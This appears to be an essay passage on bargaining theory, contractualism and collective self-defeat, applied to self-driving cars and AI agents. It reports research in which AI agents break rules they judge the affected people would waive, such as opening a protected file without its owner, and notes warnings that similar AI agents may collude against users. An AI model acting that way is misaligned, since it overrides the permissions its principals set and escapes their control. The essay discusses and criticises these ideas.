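The proof uses scale invariance to measure payoffs so that disagreement is worth (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is worth (1, 1). If the parties can also agree on lotteries, no available agreement has payoffs that add up to more than 2, because otherwise some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. Symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1) from all payoffs that add up to 2 or less. By independence, (1, 1) is still selected when we remove the payoffs that were not available.

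Suppose each guest's payoff is her share of the wine, and a quarrel gives each of them a payoff of −1. If the first guest gets a share *x*, the product is (*x* + 1)(2 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is ½. The table shows what happens if the first guest minds quarrels less and nothing else changes.

| Disagreement point | Nash product | First guest's share |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | (*x* + 1)(2 − *x*) | ½ |
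| −½, −1 | (*x* + ½)(2 − *x*) | ¾ |
| 0, −1 | *x*(2 − *x*) | all of it |

In the last row, the second guest agrees to go without wine because a quarrel would be worse. By the model's measure, she gains as much from the agreement as the first guest does, since she moves from −1 to 0 while the first guest moves from 0 to 1.

### Threat advantage

The party who loses less if talks fail has a *threat advantage*, and Nash's solution gives that party a larger share. The effect also appears in an example from Braithwaite's 1954 lecture, in which Luke plays the piano, Matthew plays the trumpet, and they live close enough to hear each other. The table lists their payoffs for one evening, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with Luke's first.

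| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| **Luke is silent** | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| **Luke plays** | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

Each man's first choice is to play alone. Luke prefers silence to both of them playing at once, while Matthew prefers both playing to silence. Braithwaite took both playing at once as the disagreement point, which gives Matthew the threat advantage because it is Luke's worst outcome but not his own. Nash's solution gives Luke only one evening in 14. Braithwaite preferred to make the two men's gains proportional to an independent measure of fair gains, which gave Luke 17 evenings in every 43.

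In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that even Braithwaite's division lets Matthew profit from his indifference to noise. He imagined Matthew as a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays violin sonatas at the same time. Because Matthew loses nothing when they both play, Braithwaite's method would let him play as often as he likes. Rawls thought that "to each according to his threat advantage" was not a principle of justice, and he concluded that bargaining theory lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

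A bargaining theorist could correctly answer that people won't sign an agreement that ignores their alternatives, but equal shares would also give both men a reason to sign. If Luke and Matthew each played on half the evenings, Matthew's average payoff would be about 0.61, well above the 0.11 he gets when both play at once. Matthew's extra evenings therefore need some other justification.

### Gauthier's rule, Rawls's rule and comparisons of welfare

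Gauthier proposed a different rule in *Morals by Agreement*. For each party, it divides what she gains from an agreement by the most she could have gained while leaving everyone else at least as well off as they would be without an agreement. It then picks the agreement that makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. With two parties, this usually makes the fractions equal.

When the first guest doesn't mind quarrels, the most that guest could gain is the whole bottle, worth 1. The most the second could gain is 2, by moving from −1 to 1. If the first guest gets ⅔ of the wine, each of them gets ⅔ of that maximum gain. Gauthier's rule therefore softens threat advantage without removing it. In Braithwaite's case it gives Luke 4/11 of the evenings. (The encyclopedia's notes print the two men's shares as 4/14 and 7/14, which don't add up to one.)

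Rawls's rule chooses the arrangement in which the person with the least has as much as possible. He meant it for the basic institutions of a society, but applying it to two guests dividing wine shows how it differs from a bargain. The rule ignores what would happen if the guests quarrelled, so it gives each of them half.

Rawls's rule also requires information that the other two don't. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method doesn't fix the unit of a person's payoffs, so a modeller may double all the second guest's numbers without changing her preferences. The table shows how this doubling affects the first guest's share, and also includes the rule of maximizing the sum of payoffs.

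| Rule | First guest's share | After doubling the second guest's numbers | Comparison between people that the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | all | all | none |
| Gauthier | ⅔ | ⅔ | none |
| Rawls | ½ | ⅔ | who is worse off |
| Largest sum | any share | nothing | who gains more |

The last two rules both require a common scale for different people's welfare. Rawls proposed comparing "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, which others can observe more easily than welfare. According to the encyclopedia, many philosophers who work with game theory think favouring any one scale builds moral judgments into the numbers.

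Avoiding a common scale also has a moral drawback. If a starving person and a well-fed one are dividing a loaf, Nash's rule and Gauthier's can reflect each person's attitude to risk and what each gets without a deal, but not the starving person's greater need for the bread.

Nash's rule can also leave someone worse off when the available options improve. Suppose two colleagues can reach payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (¾, ¾), or choose among them by lottery, and get (0, 0) if they disagree. Nash's rule picks (¾, ¾). They then discover a new method with payoffs of (1, 0.7). For any given payoff to the first colleague, the second's highest possible payoff is at least as high as before, yet Nash's rule now picks (1, 0.7), so the second drops from 0.75 to 0.7. Gauthier's rule would give each about 0.77 by a lottery between the new method and (0, 1).

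Gauthier's rule has a different fault, which Nash's avoids. If some of the parties pool what they received and apply Gauthier's rule again among themselves, one of them can end up with less. Equalizing the parties' gains avoids both faults, but the result then depends on the units used to measure those gains. No bargaining rule has every property that seems fair, so a designer who picks one has decided which kind of unfairness matters least.

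### Leben's algorithm for self-driving cars

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben applies Rawls's rule to a car that cannot avoid endangering someone. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action. It then picks the action that a self-interested person would accept from a fair starting position, in which she does not know whose place she will occupy. Leben adopts Rawls's assumption that such a person would use *maximin*, choosing the action whose worst result is least bad.

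| | Passenger | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drive on** | 99% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| **Swerve** | 40% | 99% | 99% | 40% |

In this example the car swerves. Under a rule that puts the driver's interests first, which Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) calls a "Randian algorithm", it would drive on. Leben uses survival chances as the common scale that Rawls's rule requires. A 10% chance counts the same for a rich person as for a poor one, so the car needs no information about anyone's status.

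Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we have reason to reject this way of distributing risk. One difficulty is that maximin doesn't account for how many people are in danger. Suppose driving on leaves each of five pedestrians with a 1% chance of survival, and swerving leaves a sixth with none. Maximin favors the option with the higher minimum chance of survival, so the car drives on and can expect to kill almost five people instead of one.

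The rule also has trouble with lotteries. If one action would certainly kill one person and the other would certainly kill five, the lowest chance of survival is zero either way. But if the car chooses between the two actions by coin toss, everyone has a 50% chance. Maximin ranks the coin toss above both actions, although it kills three people on average. A designer can forbid lotteries, but then has to explain why people who care only about their lowest chance of survival would agree to that.

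Survival chances omit injuries as well. The car would paralyse one person for certain rather than expose another to a 1% risk of death.

Self-interested people also seem unlikely to choose maximin. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six pedestrians in the first case has an 83% chance of living if the car swerves and about an 18% chance if it drives on. Rawls defended maximin for a choice in which people have no reliable probabilities and could face intolerable results, whereas Leben's car uses estimates of the probabilities.

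In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben gives a general reason not to trust intuitions about such cases. He thinks designers should judge an algorithm by how well it solves the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, not by how well it imitates the psychology that evolved to solve that problem. This is a reply to someone who is only shocked that the car kills five people. It doesn't meet the other objections, because the coin toss follows from maximin itself, and the doubt about maximin is about what self-interested people would choose.

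In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White object to any derivation of crash rules from self-interest and ignorance, arguing that it overlooks the difference between people already involved in a crash and people who are not. Someone on the pavement, away from the danger, may have a claim against the car turning towards her, but a person who doesn't know whether she will be on the pavement or in the road can't appeal to that claim. Hübner and White would keep the aim of minimizing harm and add constraints that protect the uninvolved.

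### Imagining the bargain

Real parties often can't negotiate, because one of them is absent or there is no time. In *virtual bargaining*, a person imagines what the parties would agree to if they could talk. Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater introduced the idea to explain how people coordinate. Suppose two players must each pick A or B without communicating. They get 10 and 9 if both pick A, 1 and 11 if both pick B, and nothing if they differ. Both matching choices are equilibria, but the first player would never accept B in a negotiation, so each player can infer that they should pick A.

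Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested whether people use the same method to decide when they may break a moral rule. In their scenario, a rich stranger offers a man named Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue. In the first experiment, 360 people each judged ten kinds of damage, all at the same reward, which was set between $100 and $1 million for each person. For some participants, the stranger instead threatened to kill Hank's son. Another 100 people said how much money they would want for letting someone do the same damage to their own property.

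Participants accepted the damage more often when the stranger offered more and less often when people would want more compensation for it. A strict rule against touching other people's property predicts neither effect. Yet about 60% of participants rejected every case they saw, exactly as such a rule predicts.

The researchers also asked how much of the money Hank would owe his neighbour. Many participants chose half, even for a repainted mailbox. Others chose roughly what the damage would cost the neighbour. Both answers could result from a negotiation, since the neighbour could insist on compensation or hold out for an equal share.

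A second experiment tested whether participants simply wanted Hank to do good with the money. Hank can earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger he can't contact. He has also read about Carol, whose house someone repainted by mistake. Of the 163 participants in the analysis, 42% wanted Hank to accept and pay only Steve, and 42% wanted him to refuse. Nobody wanted him to pay only Carol, and fewer than 2% wanted him to give the money to charity, which would probably have done the most good.

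A duty to repair the damage one causes could also explain why Hank owes Steve and not Carol. It explains the equal split less well, because repainting a mailbox costs far less than half a million dollars. In the final two experiments, with 727 participants in total, people chose to accept and share the money more often when Hank's neighbour was reasonable than when he was unreasonable and protective of his house. They seem to have imagined bargaining with that particular man rather than an average person.

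This method gives difficult people more protection than easygoing ones. It also depends on guessing correctly what others would agree to. Levine and colleagues warn that people may bend the imagined bargain to suit themselves, like someone who decides that his neighbour never liked the lawn he is about to damage. Even if the neighbour would have agreed, anyone who thinks that only actual consent waives a right will say that Hank wrongs him.

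### Resource-rational contractualism for AI

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes *contractualism* as the standard for AI systems. The paper uses the term broadly, for the view that morality depends on what the people affected would agree to. Because those people can rarely all negotiate, the system chooses among substitutes that take less effort, such as simulating the negotiation, universalizing or following an established rule. It spends more effort when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

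The case for this flexibility is strongest where a rule temporarily serves no purpose. In one of their examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but the hosts of a New Year's Eve party have invited all the neighbours it affects, who have all agreed to the noise. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban. A system that had information about the agreement, and treated the ban as a rough substitute for one, could conclude that there was no reason to enforce it.

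The researchers tested the idea on several language models, using 240 cases an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner is out of reach. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and simulating a bargain led to the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules wrote short answers and did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a bargain were right almost every time but wrote the longest answers. When a model first had to choose between the two methods, its accuracy and answer length fell in between. The prompt to choose appeared to help most with o4-mini, the smallest model in the test.

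These scores show that a prompt can change how a model reasons, but they are not evidence that the reasoning is morally better. The researchers wrote the answer key, and in the hard cases they counted as correct the answer that a simulated bargain would produce. Someone who thinks an agent should never open a protected file without permission would mark the same answers wrong.

They also suggest a formula for choosing a method. The system estimates the Nash product of everyone's gains under each method, subtracts a penalty for the computation and other resources the method uses, and picks the highest result. Subtracting a penalty loses scale invariance, Nash's main advantage. If the modeller doubles one person's numbers, the product doubles while the penalty stays the same, so the system may pick a method that uses more resources. The designer therefore needs a common scale again. A program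 must also exclude agreements under which people lose, because the product of two losses is positive. Otherwise, a plan under which two people lose 10 each would score 100, while one under which they gain 5 each would score 25.

### Comparing objections

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is permissible if principles that nobody could reasonably reject allow it. The theory doesn't multiply or add gains. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) turns it into a procedure for household robots and assistants. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and only on grounds that anyone in her position could share. Every objection gets a weight, and the strongest one prevails, however many people are on the other side.

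In one example, an assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell the person's partner. Telling the partner would support the partner's autonomy by allowing better-informed choices, but this has a weight of 2 and the smoker's privacy has a weight of 3, so the assistant keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to disclosure, the privacy objection would no longer apply, so the framework handles consent better than a fixed penalty does.

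But comparing a weight of 3 with a weight of 2 assumes that both people use the same scale. A partner who claimed a weight of 4 would get the information. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the result this way, but expect that designers would usually set the weights or infer them from context.

Ignoring the number of people affected protects one person from bearing a serious harm so that many others can avoid a trivial one. It is harder to defend when the harms are equal. If a runaway train will kill either five people or one, all six have equally strong objections to dying, so the opposing objections defeat each other and the framework doesn't determine whom to save. Many people who reject utilitarianism still think one should save the five, all else being equal.

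### Whether agreement creates rights

If rights came from agreement, a bargaining model could explain them without assuming any. The case of Luke and Matthew shows why this is difficult. Braithwaite supposed that both men play if they fail to agree, but the law could forbid one or both from playing without the other's consent. The table applies Nash's solution under four rules about who may play without the other's consent.

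| Who may play without an agreement | Disagreement point | Luke's share of the evenings |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0, 1/9 | 7% |
| neither | 1/6, 0 | 31% |
| only Luke | 1, 2/9 | 100% |
| only Matthew | 1/2, 1 | 0% |

The men have the same tastes and instruments in every row, and only their rights differ. In the last two rows, one man already has his best outcome and has no reason to bargain.

Hank's case works the same way. Suppose his neighbour would want $20,000 for having his house painted blue, and both men's payoffs are in dollars. If Hank may not paint without permission, Nash's solution gives the neighbour $510,000 of the stranger's million, and each man gains $490,000. If Hank may paint whatever he likes, he keeps the million because the neighbour has nothing to trade. Participants who thought the neighbour deserved half had already assumed that Hank needed his permission.

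The two proposals for AI also start from rights. Levine, Franklin and colleagues count only agreements free of deception, manipulation and coercion. Deciding whether an offer is coercive often requires knowing what the other person was already entitled to. In the framework of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, only the owner of information can raise a privacy objection to sharing it, and the program treats ownership as settled.

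Gauthier saw the problem and tried to solve it within his theory. He required that nobody enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off, arguing that people will not keep a bargain that rests on such advantages. For example, if masters free their slaves in return for a promise of continued service, the former slaves have no reason to serve once the masters have given up their power. But if the masters can take that power back, the former slaves do have a reason to keep serving, and the argument no longer supports the requirement, even though slavery is just as wrong.

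Rawls removed threats from bargaining by having people choose principles without knowing their own strength or wealth. That gives the weak a better result, but only because Rawls had already decided that strength and wealth should not affect the terms. People can still change their existing rights by agreement, as when neighbours permit a late party. A machine could safely use a bargaining model to arrange such changes if someone else had already settled what each party may refuse.

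### Those with nothing to offer

Infants and animals can't negotiate, and future people can't reward or punish people alive now. Suppose two adults working together can grow 90 baskets of food, and an infant contributes nothing. If all three are parties to the bargain and would get nothing without an agreement, Nash's solution gives each of them, including the infant, an equal share of 30 baskets. If only the adults are parties, each gets 45, so self-interest gives them no reason to include her.

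Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves animals and some severely disabled people outside the morality it justifies. Parents who love their child will feed her, but under this theory her food depends on their affection, and a child nobody loves has no claim to it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open how people decide who counts as an affected party.

Contractualists can reply that a trustee should speak for those who can't speak for themselves. Scanlon discussed this idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where the test is whether a trustee could reasonably reject a principle on their behalf. The reply suits his theory better than Gauthier's, because Scanlon holds that people have reason to justify their conduct to others whether or not they benefit from doing so. Gauthier's bargainers are self-interested, so they have no more reason to admit an infant's trustee than to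 admit the infant.

Contractualism has similar trouble as a theory of how people think. *Resource rational contractualism* sets out the psychological theory behind the AI proposal. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that this theory cannot easily explain many ordinary moral judgments about animals and future people. Lloyd adds that rival theories based on duties or consequences can explain more of people's judgments than contractualism's defenders allow.

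A designer could add trustees to any of these models, but would have to decide how much each trustee can demand. In the smoking example, a designer who added a dog made ill by the smoke would have to choose how heavily to weigh its health against the smoker's privacy. In a Nash bargain, the designer would have to choose the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. If that outcome is life in a cramped pen, a pig's trustee may accept a slightly larger pen. If it is life without confinement, the trustee may refuse every pen the farmer offers.

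## What happens when many agents follow the same moral rule

A parent, like a trustee, has a duty to look after a particular person. In a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two parents cannot communicate, and each can either benefit her own child or give the other's child a somewhat larger benefit. Suppose the benefits are 1 and 2. The first number in each cell is what the first parent's child gets.

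| | Second parent helps the first's child | Second parent helps her own |
|---|---|---|
| **First parent helps the second's child** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First parent helps her own** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Claudia and Laura face these payoffs, although neither parent is selfish. Each has a duty to favour her own child, and doing so gets that child 1 more, whatever the other parent does. But each child gets only 1 if both parents do their duty, and 2 if both neglect it. Someone who judged each parent's act separately would approve of both and miss the loss to the children.

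Parfit calls a moral theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone follows it successfully, they achieve the aims it gives each of them less well than if nobody had followed it. This can happen whenever a theory gives different people different aims. Parfit thinks it is rare when two parents each put their own children first, but common when many parents do. A fisherman who limits his catch feeds his own children slightly less well, but if no fisherman limits his catch, all the children eat much worse. Lawyers who put their own clients first, and governments that put their own citizens first, can cause the same problem.

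A constraint against killing can be collectively self-defeating. *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton 2020) discusses a case by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless treated. Each has a drug that prevents one of the owner's killings if the owner takes it, or two of the other person's if the other person takes it. Whatever the other does, each will kill one fewer child by taking their own drug than by giving it away. But if both take their own drug, each kills two children, and if they exchange drugs, each kills one.

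### Whether self-defeat refutes a duty

Self-interest is self-defeating in the same way, but Parfit does not think this refutes it as a theory of rationality, because it is only about how each person can do best for herself. On most views, he argues, morality is about how we should all act, so a moral theory must be wrong if everyone fails by its own standard when all follow it. He proposes that in such cases everyone should ideally do what best achieves each person's aims. When some people won't, a person should still do her part if she expects enough others to do theirs.

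Suppose each of ten parents can spend 1 unit on her own child or give it to a clinic, where it provides 0.2 units to every parent's child. If all contribute, each child gets 2 units instead of 1. If six contribute, their children get 1.2, which is more than if nobody had. If five contribute, their children get 1, the same as if nobody had. So a parent should contribute if she expects at least six contributors including herself, even though her own child would always get 0.8 more if she didn't.

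Parfit also argues that ordinary morality almost recommends this revision. If the two parents could talk, each could do best for her own child by promising to help the other's child if the other promised the same. But he accepts that people should not always be disposed to act on the revised rule. If two strangers can each save either one of their own children or three of the other's, love may lead both to save their own, so that two children live instead of six. Parfit thinks this is a loss worth accepting for parents to love their children.

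Critics reply that ordinary morality doesn't need the revision. Arthur Kuflik argued that it already requires the fishermen to agree on limits if they can, and forbids each from free riding on the others' restraint. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, reports that Parfit conceded the point. Adams adds that Parfit's argument does not cover the deeper conflicts between loyalty and impartiality, which arise when some people's children gain from general loyalty and others' lose.

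Adams also distinguishes aiming at an action from aiming at an outcome. A doctor who aims at an action does the best he can for the patient in front of him, even if this stops him earning the money for equipment that would help future patients more. A doctor who aims at an outcome tries to make his whole career go as well as possible for his patients. Charlie and Debbie's dilemma arises only if they aim at an outcome, since each is trying to minimize the killings he or she will commit later. A constraint that covers only killings in the present choice does not tell either of them who should get the drug, because giving someone medicine is not killing. So a designer creates this dilemma by penalizing a machine for all its future killings, and avoids it by penalizing only killings in the present choice.

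Other replies reject Parfit's standard. Adams asks why a moral theory should be faulted because perfect obedience to it by everyone would have worse results than perfect obedience to another theory, when neither will ever happen. He thinks the effects of publicly teaching a code matter more, and these can be quite different from the effects of perfect obedience. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, argues that morality itself is sometimes self-defeating in this way. If so, being self-defeating cannot be a sign that a moral theory is wrong.

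Fullhart (2023) explains in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* why there is no contradiction. A parent compares her own two acts, taking the other parent's act as given. The complaint that her duty defeats itself rests on comparing pairs of acts, one by each parent, and she cannot choose a pair. Fullhart concludes that self-defeat as such is no reason to reject a theory of what people ought to do all things considered, though he allows that theories of morality might have to meet a further condition.

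The table therefore shows that a duty can lead to a loss when many people follow it without coordinating. Showing that the duty is mistaken requires a further premise about why people have it. If parents should favour their own children only because children do best that way, the duty has no basis where children do worse. If parents should do so because of their relationship with their children, the duty still holds despite the loss. Likewise, if the surgeon in Transplant must not operate because the healthy patient has a claim against her, he keeps that claim even when many surgeons' restraint leads to more deaths. Someone who thinks a duty is mistaken should change the rule, while someone who accepts the duty despite the loss can keep the rule and look for ways to coordinate.

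### Conditional cooperators

Gauthier proposed that agents coordinate by making their cooperation conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that benefiting oneself is not always wrong, but that in this game both players prefer the outcome in which both act altruistically to the one in which both act selfishly. Gauthier thought this showed something important about morality. His *constrained maximizer* does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs, and otherwise pursues her own interests. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what is best for herself at the time.

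If people can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximizers get 2 each in the traders' game, and every other pair gets 1 each. Constrained maximization therefore never does worse than the alternative and sometimes does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two main objections. Critics ask how someone can bind herself to act against her interests when the time comes, and they doubt that people can recognize each other's dispositions.

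Whether constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones depends on how reliably they can tell the two types apart. Suppose constrained maximizers always recognize each other but mistake a straightforward maximizer for one of their own with probability *q*, and let *r* be their share of the population. A constrained maximizer's expected payoff is 2*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*), and a straightforward maximizer's is *r*(1 + 2*q*) + (1 − *r*). The constrained maximizer does better when *q* is less than *r*/(1 + *r*). That limit is one third if half the population is constrained, but only about 9% if a tenth is.

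Both objections are weaker for machines, because a programmer can fix a program's disposition and let others inspect it. Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), wrote such agents as computer programs and played them against amoral competitors in a tournament that included the prisoner's dilemma. The agents could test one another's principles before choosing. His *conditional cooperator* cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. His *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only when that is necessary to get the other's cooperation. The table shows what the agent in each row gets against the agent in each column, using the traders' payoffs.

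| | Unconditional cooperator | Defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the others against every opponent. It beats the conditional cooperator only by exploiting agents that cooperate unconditionally, and Danielson titled one chapter "A Moral Monster?" The tournament supports the claim that a constrained agent can outcompete an amoral one, but not the claim that the most successful constraint is the right one, since the winner treats the most generous agents worst.

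### Programs that read one another

If two programs each need to know whether the other will cooperate before deciding, both can wait forever. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) avoided this loop by letting programs compare their code. In his *program equilibrium*, no player can gain by submitting a different program. For example, Claudia and Laura could both submit "If the other program is identical to this one, perform; otherwise break." Both then perform and get 2. If only one of them submits a different program, she gets at most 1.

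This solution is fragile, because one extra space in Laura's program makes it different from Claudia's. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) proposed a sturdier design. With a small probability *e*, the program performs without checking. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs always stop, because eventually one of the simulations performs without checking. If Laura's program always breaks, Claudia's performs with probability *e*, so Laura expects 3*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*. She therefore gains nothing by cheating if *e* is at most ½.

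Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other's code can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure alone, much as the folk theorem allows in repeated games. Some of these equilibria are fair and others are unfair, so a designer still has to choose among them.

AI systems rarely publish their code, but they may have evidence that they tend to decide alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score for their partner, from 0% to 100%, before a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. As the score rose, six models switched from always defecting to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at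 all at 100%.

The researchers also model this reasoning. A player considering a switch from performing to breaking assumes that her partner will switch with her with probability *b*. In the traders' game, breaking is then worth *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*, so performing is better if *b* is greater than ½. *Homo moralis* has the same formula with the degree of morality *k* in place of *b*, but *k* measures the player's values rather than her beliefs. The models' explanations of their choices commonly mentioned their own payoffs and rarely the total for both players, so most of this cooperation seems to come from prediction rather than morality.

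Whether the prediction is sound depends on what the score measures. Some philosophers deny that a player should treat her own choice as evidence about someone else's. This reasoning is more plausible for two copies of one program than for two strangers. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that supposedly came from coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about how a partner will act. An opponent could therefore exploit these models with an invented score. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties.

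### Mandatory settings for self-driving cars

When agents can't recognize one another, the law can make everyone follow the same rule. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports surveys of Americans. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People wanted others to buy such cars but would themselves rather have a car that protected its passengers.

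A simple model shows why this is a social dilemma. Suppose each year a person has a one in a million chance of riding in a car that must kill either its passenger or five pedestrians. If everyone walks equally often, she also has a five in a million chance of being one of the pedestrians. The table gives her chance of dying, in millionths.

| | Other cars minimize deaths | Other cars protect passengers |
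|---|---|---|
| **Her car minimizes deaths** | 1 | 6 |
| **Her car protects her** | 0 | 5 |

A passenger is safer in a car programmed to protect her, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses such a car, each person's risk is five times what it would be if all cars minimized deaths. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller therefore argue in *Autonomous Cars* (2017) that the government should require one ethics setting for all cars, which would minimize harm to everyone on the road. They reject the objection that this is paternalistic or disregards people's moral disagreements, because people who disagree about ethics would all be safer under the rule.

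That last claim depends on the equal risks in the table. Someone who rides every day and never walks has a risk of 1 under the mandatory setting and 0 without it, so the setting makes her worse off. The government may still be justified in overriding her interests, but it needs a moral argument about fair risks, not only an appeal to mutual advantage. Mutual advantage also doesn't show that a car may turn towards someone on the pavement to save more people in the road, because any common rule that made everyone safer would be an improvement, including one that protected bystanders.

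A mandatory setting could increase deaths. Participants in the 2016 surveys said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to sacrifice passengers. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers and the rule keeps people from buying them, the rule could cause more deaths in ordinary accidents than it prevents in rare dilemmas.

### An AI that cannot defect

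People could instead choose to use an AI agent that cannot defect. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model a population that plays prisoner's dilemmas through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake. People can see which AI a partner uses but not which type of person the partner is. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one does whatever its user wants.

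Suppose the numbers in the traders' table are material payoffs, and conditional cooperators get a bonus of 2 from mutual cooperation, which makes it worth 4 to them. Without AI, a conditional cooperator who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *p* expects 4*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from defecting. She cooperates only if *p* is at least ½. Since selfish people always defect, cooperation requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators.

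Moral AI lowers this threshold. A conditional cooperator who sees that her partner's AI cannot defect will cooperate with it. If conditional cooperators make up a share *x* of the population and nobody else has adopted moral AI, using it is worth 4*x*, compared with 1 from mutual defection, so it is worth adopting when *x* is greater than ¼. Between ¼ and ½, some conditional cooperators adopt it, which produces cooperation where there would otherwise be none.

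But selfish people can see the constraint too, and they exploit it. The table applies Ao and Wu's formulas to the running example.

| Share of conditional cooperators | How many of them use moral AI | Their average material payoff | Selfish people's material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 30% | 22% | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ao and Wu assume that types with higher material payoffs become more common. A population that starts with 40% conditional cooperators then moves towards 25%, where nobody uses moral AI and everyone defects. Without moral AI, everyone would have defected from the start and earned 1, and the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%. Moral AI produces cooperation for a time, but it reduces the number of people who want it, eventually to zero.

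Small imperfections change where the decline ends. If people see a partner's choice of AI only 80% of the time, moral AI is less useful, and the decline stops at about 31%. If the constraint fails 10% of the time, users can occasionally defect while still looking trustworthy, so they keep using the AI for longer and the decline continues to about 24%.

The result changes if people may refuse to interact. In one equilibrium, everyone, including the selfish, uses moral AI and refuses to interact with anyone who doesn't. Everyone gets a payoff of 2, so selfish people have no advantage and the share of conditional cooperators does not fall. This holds as long as refusing is worth more than being exploited and less than mutual cooperation. But other equilibria still favour the selfish. If refusing is worth ½, they exist even when conditional cooperators are between 12.5% and 25% of the population,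 a range in which no one uses moral AI in the original model. A right to refuse therefore helps only if people also come to expect one another to use it.

The model contains no data about real users, and preferences may change much more slowly than AI products. Its moral AI is also an unconditional cooperator, the easiest of Danielson's agents to exploit. Selfish people would gain less from an AI that cooperated only with partners that would cooperate in return. Even if the model is right, the decline is a strategic disadvantage of the constraint and doesn't show that exploiting people was permissible. "Moral" should be read with the same caution as "cooperation" earlier, because an AI that can never defect would also keep every price-fixing agreement.

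### Who is to blame when nobody could have prevented the harm alone

Judging one act at a time also makes blame hard to assign. Suppose a river becomes undrinkable if at least six of ten factories discharge waste, and all ten do. No factory could have kept the river drinkable by stopping alone, so a measure of blame based on the difference each one made assigns zero blame to every factory.

Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start with groups instead. A group's blame depends on how much its members could together have lowered the chance of the harm, and on the cost of coordinating. They divide this blame among individuals with the *Shapley value*, which is the average difference a member makes by joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join one by one. Five of the ten factories must stop to keep the river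 clean, so only the fifth to join changes the outcome. Each is equally likely to be fifth, so each gets a tenth of the blame.

If a million people contribute equally to a harm, however, each person's share of the responsibility is a millionth, which may seem too lenient for someone who contributed deliberately. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees hold an agent responsible for a result if she acted intentionally, her act was a cause of it, and she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid being a cause. They do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the contributors. An act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Any six discharges were enough to spoil the river, and each was necessary to some set of six, so all ten factories are responsible. The SS officer Franz is also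 responsible, even if Hans was certain to replace him, because Franz's act was enough to kill the victim and he could have refused.

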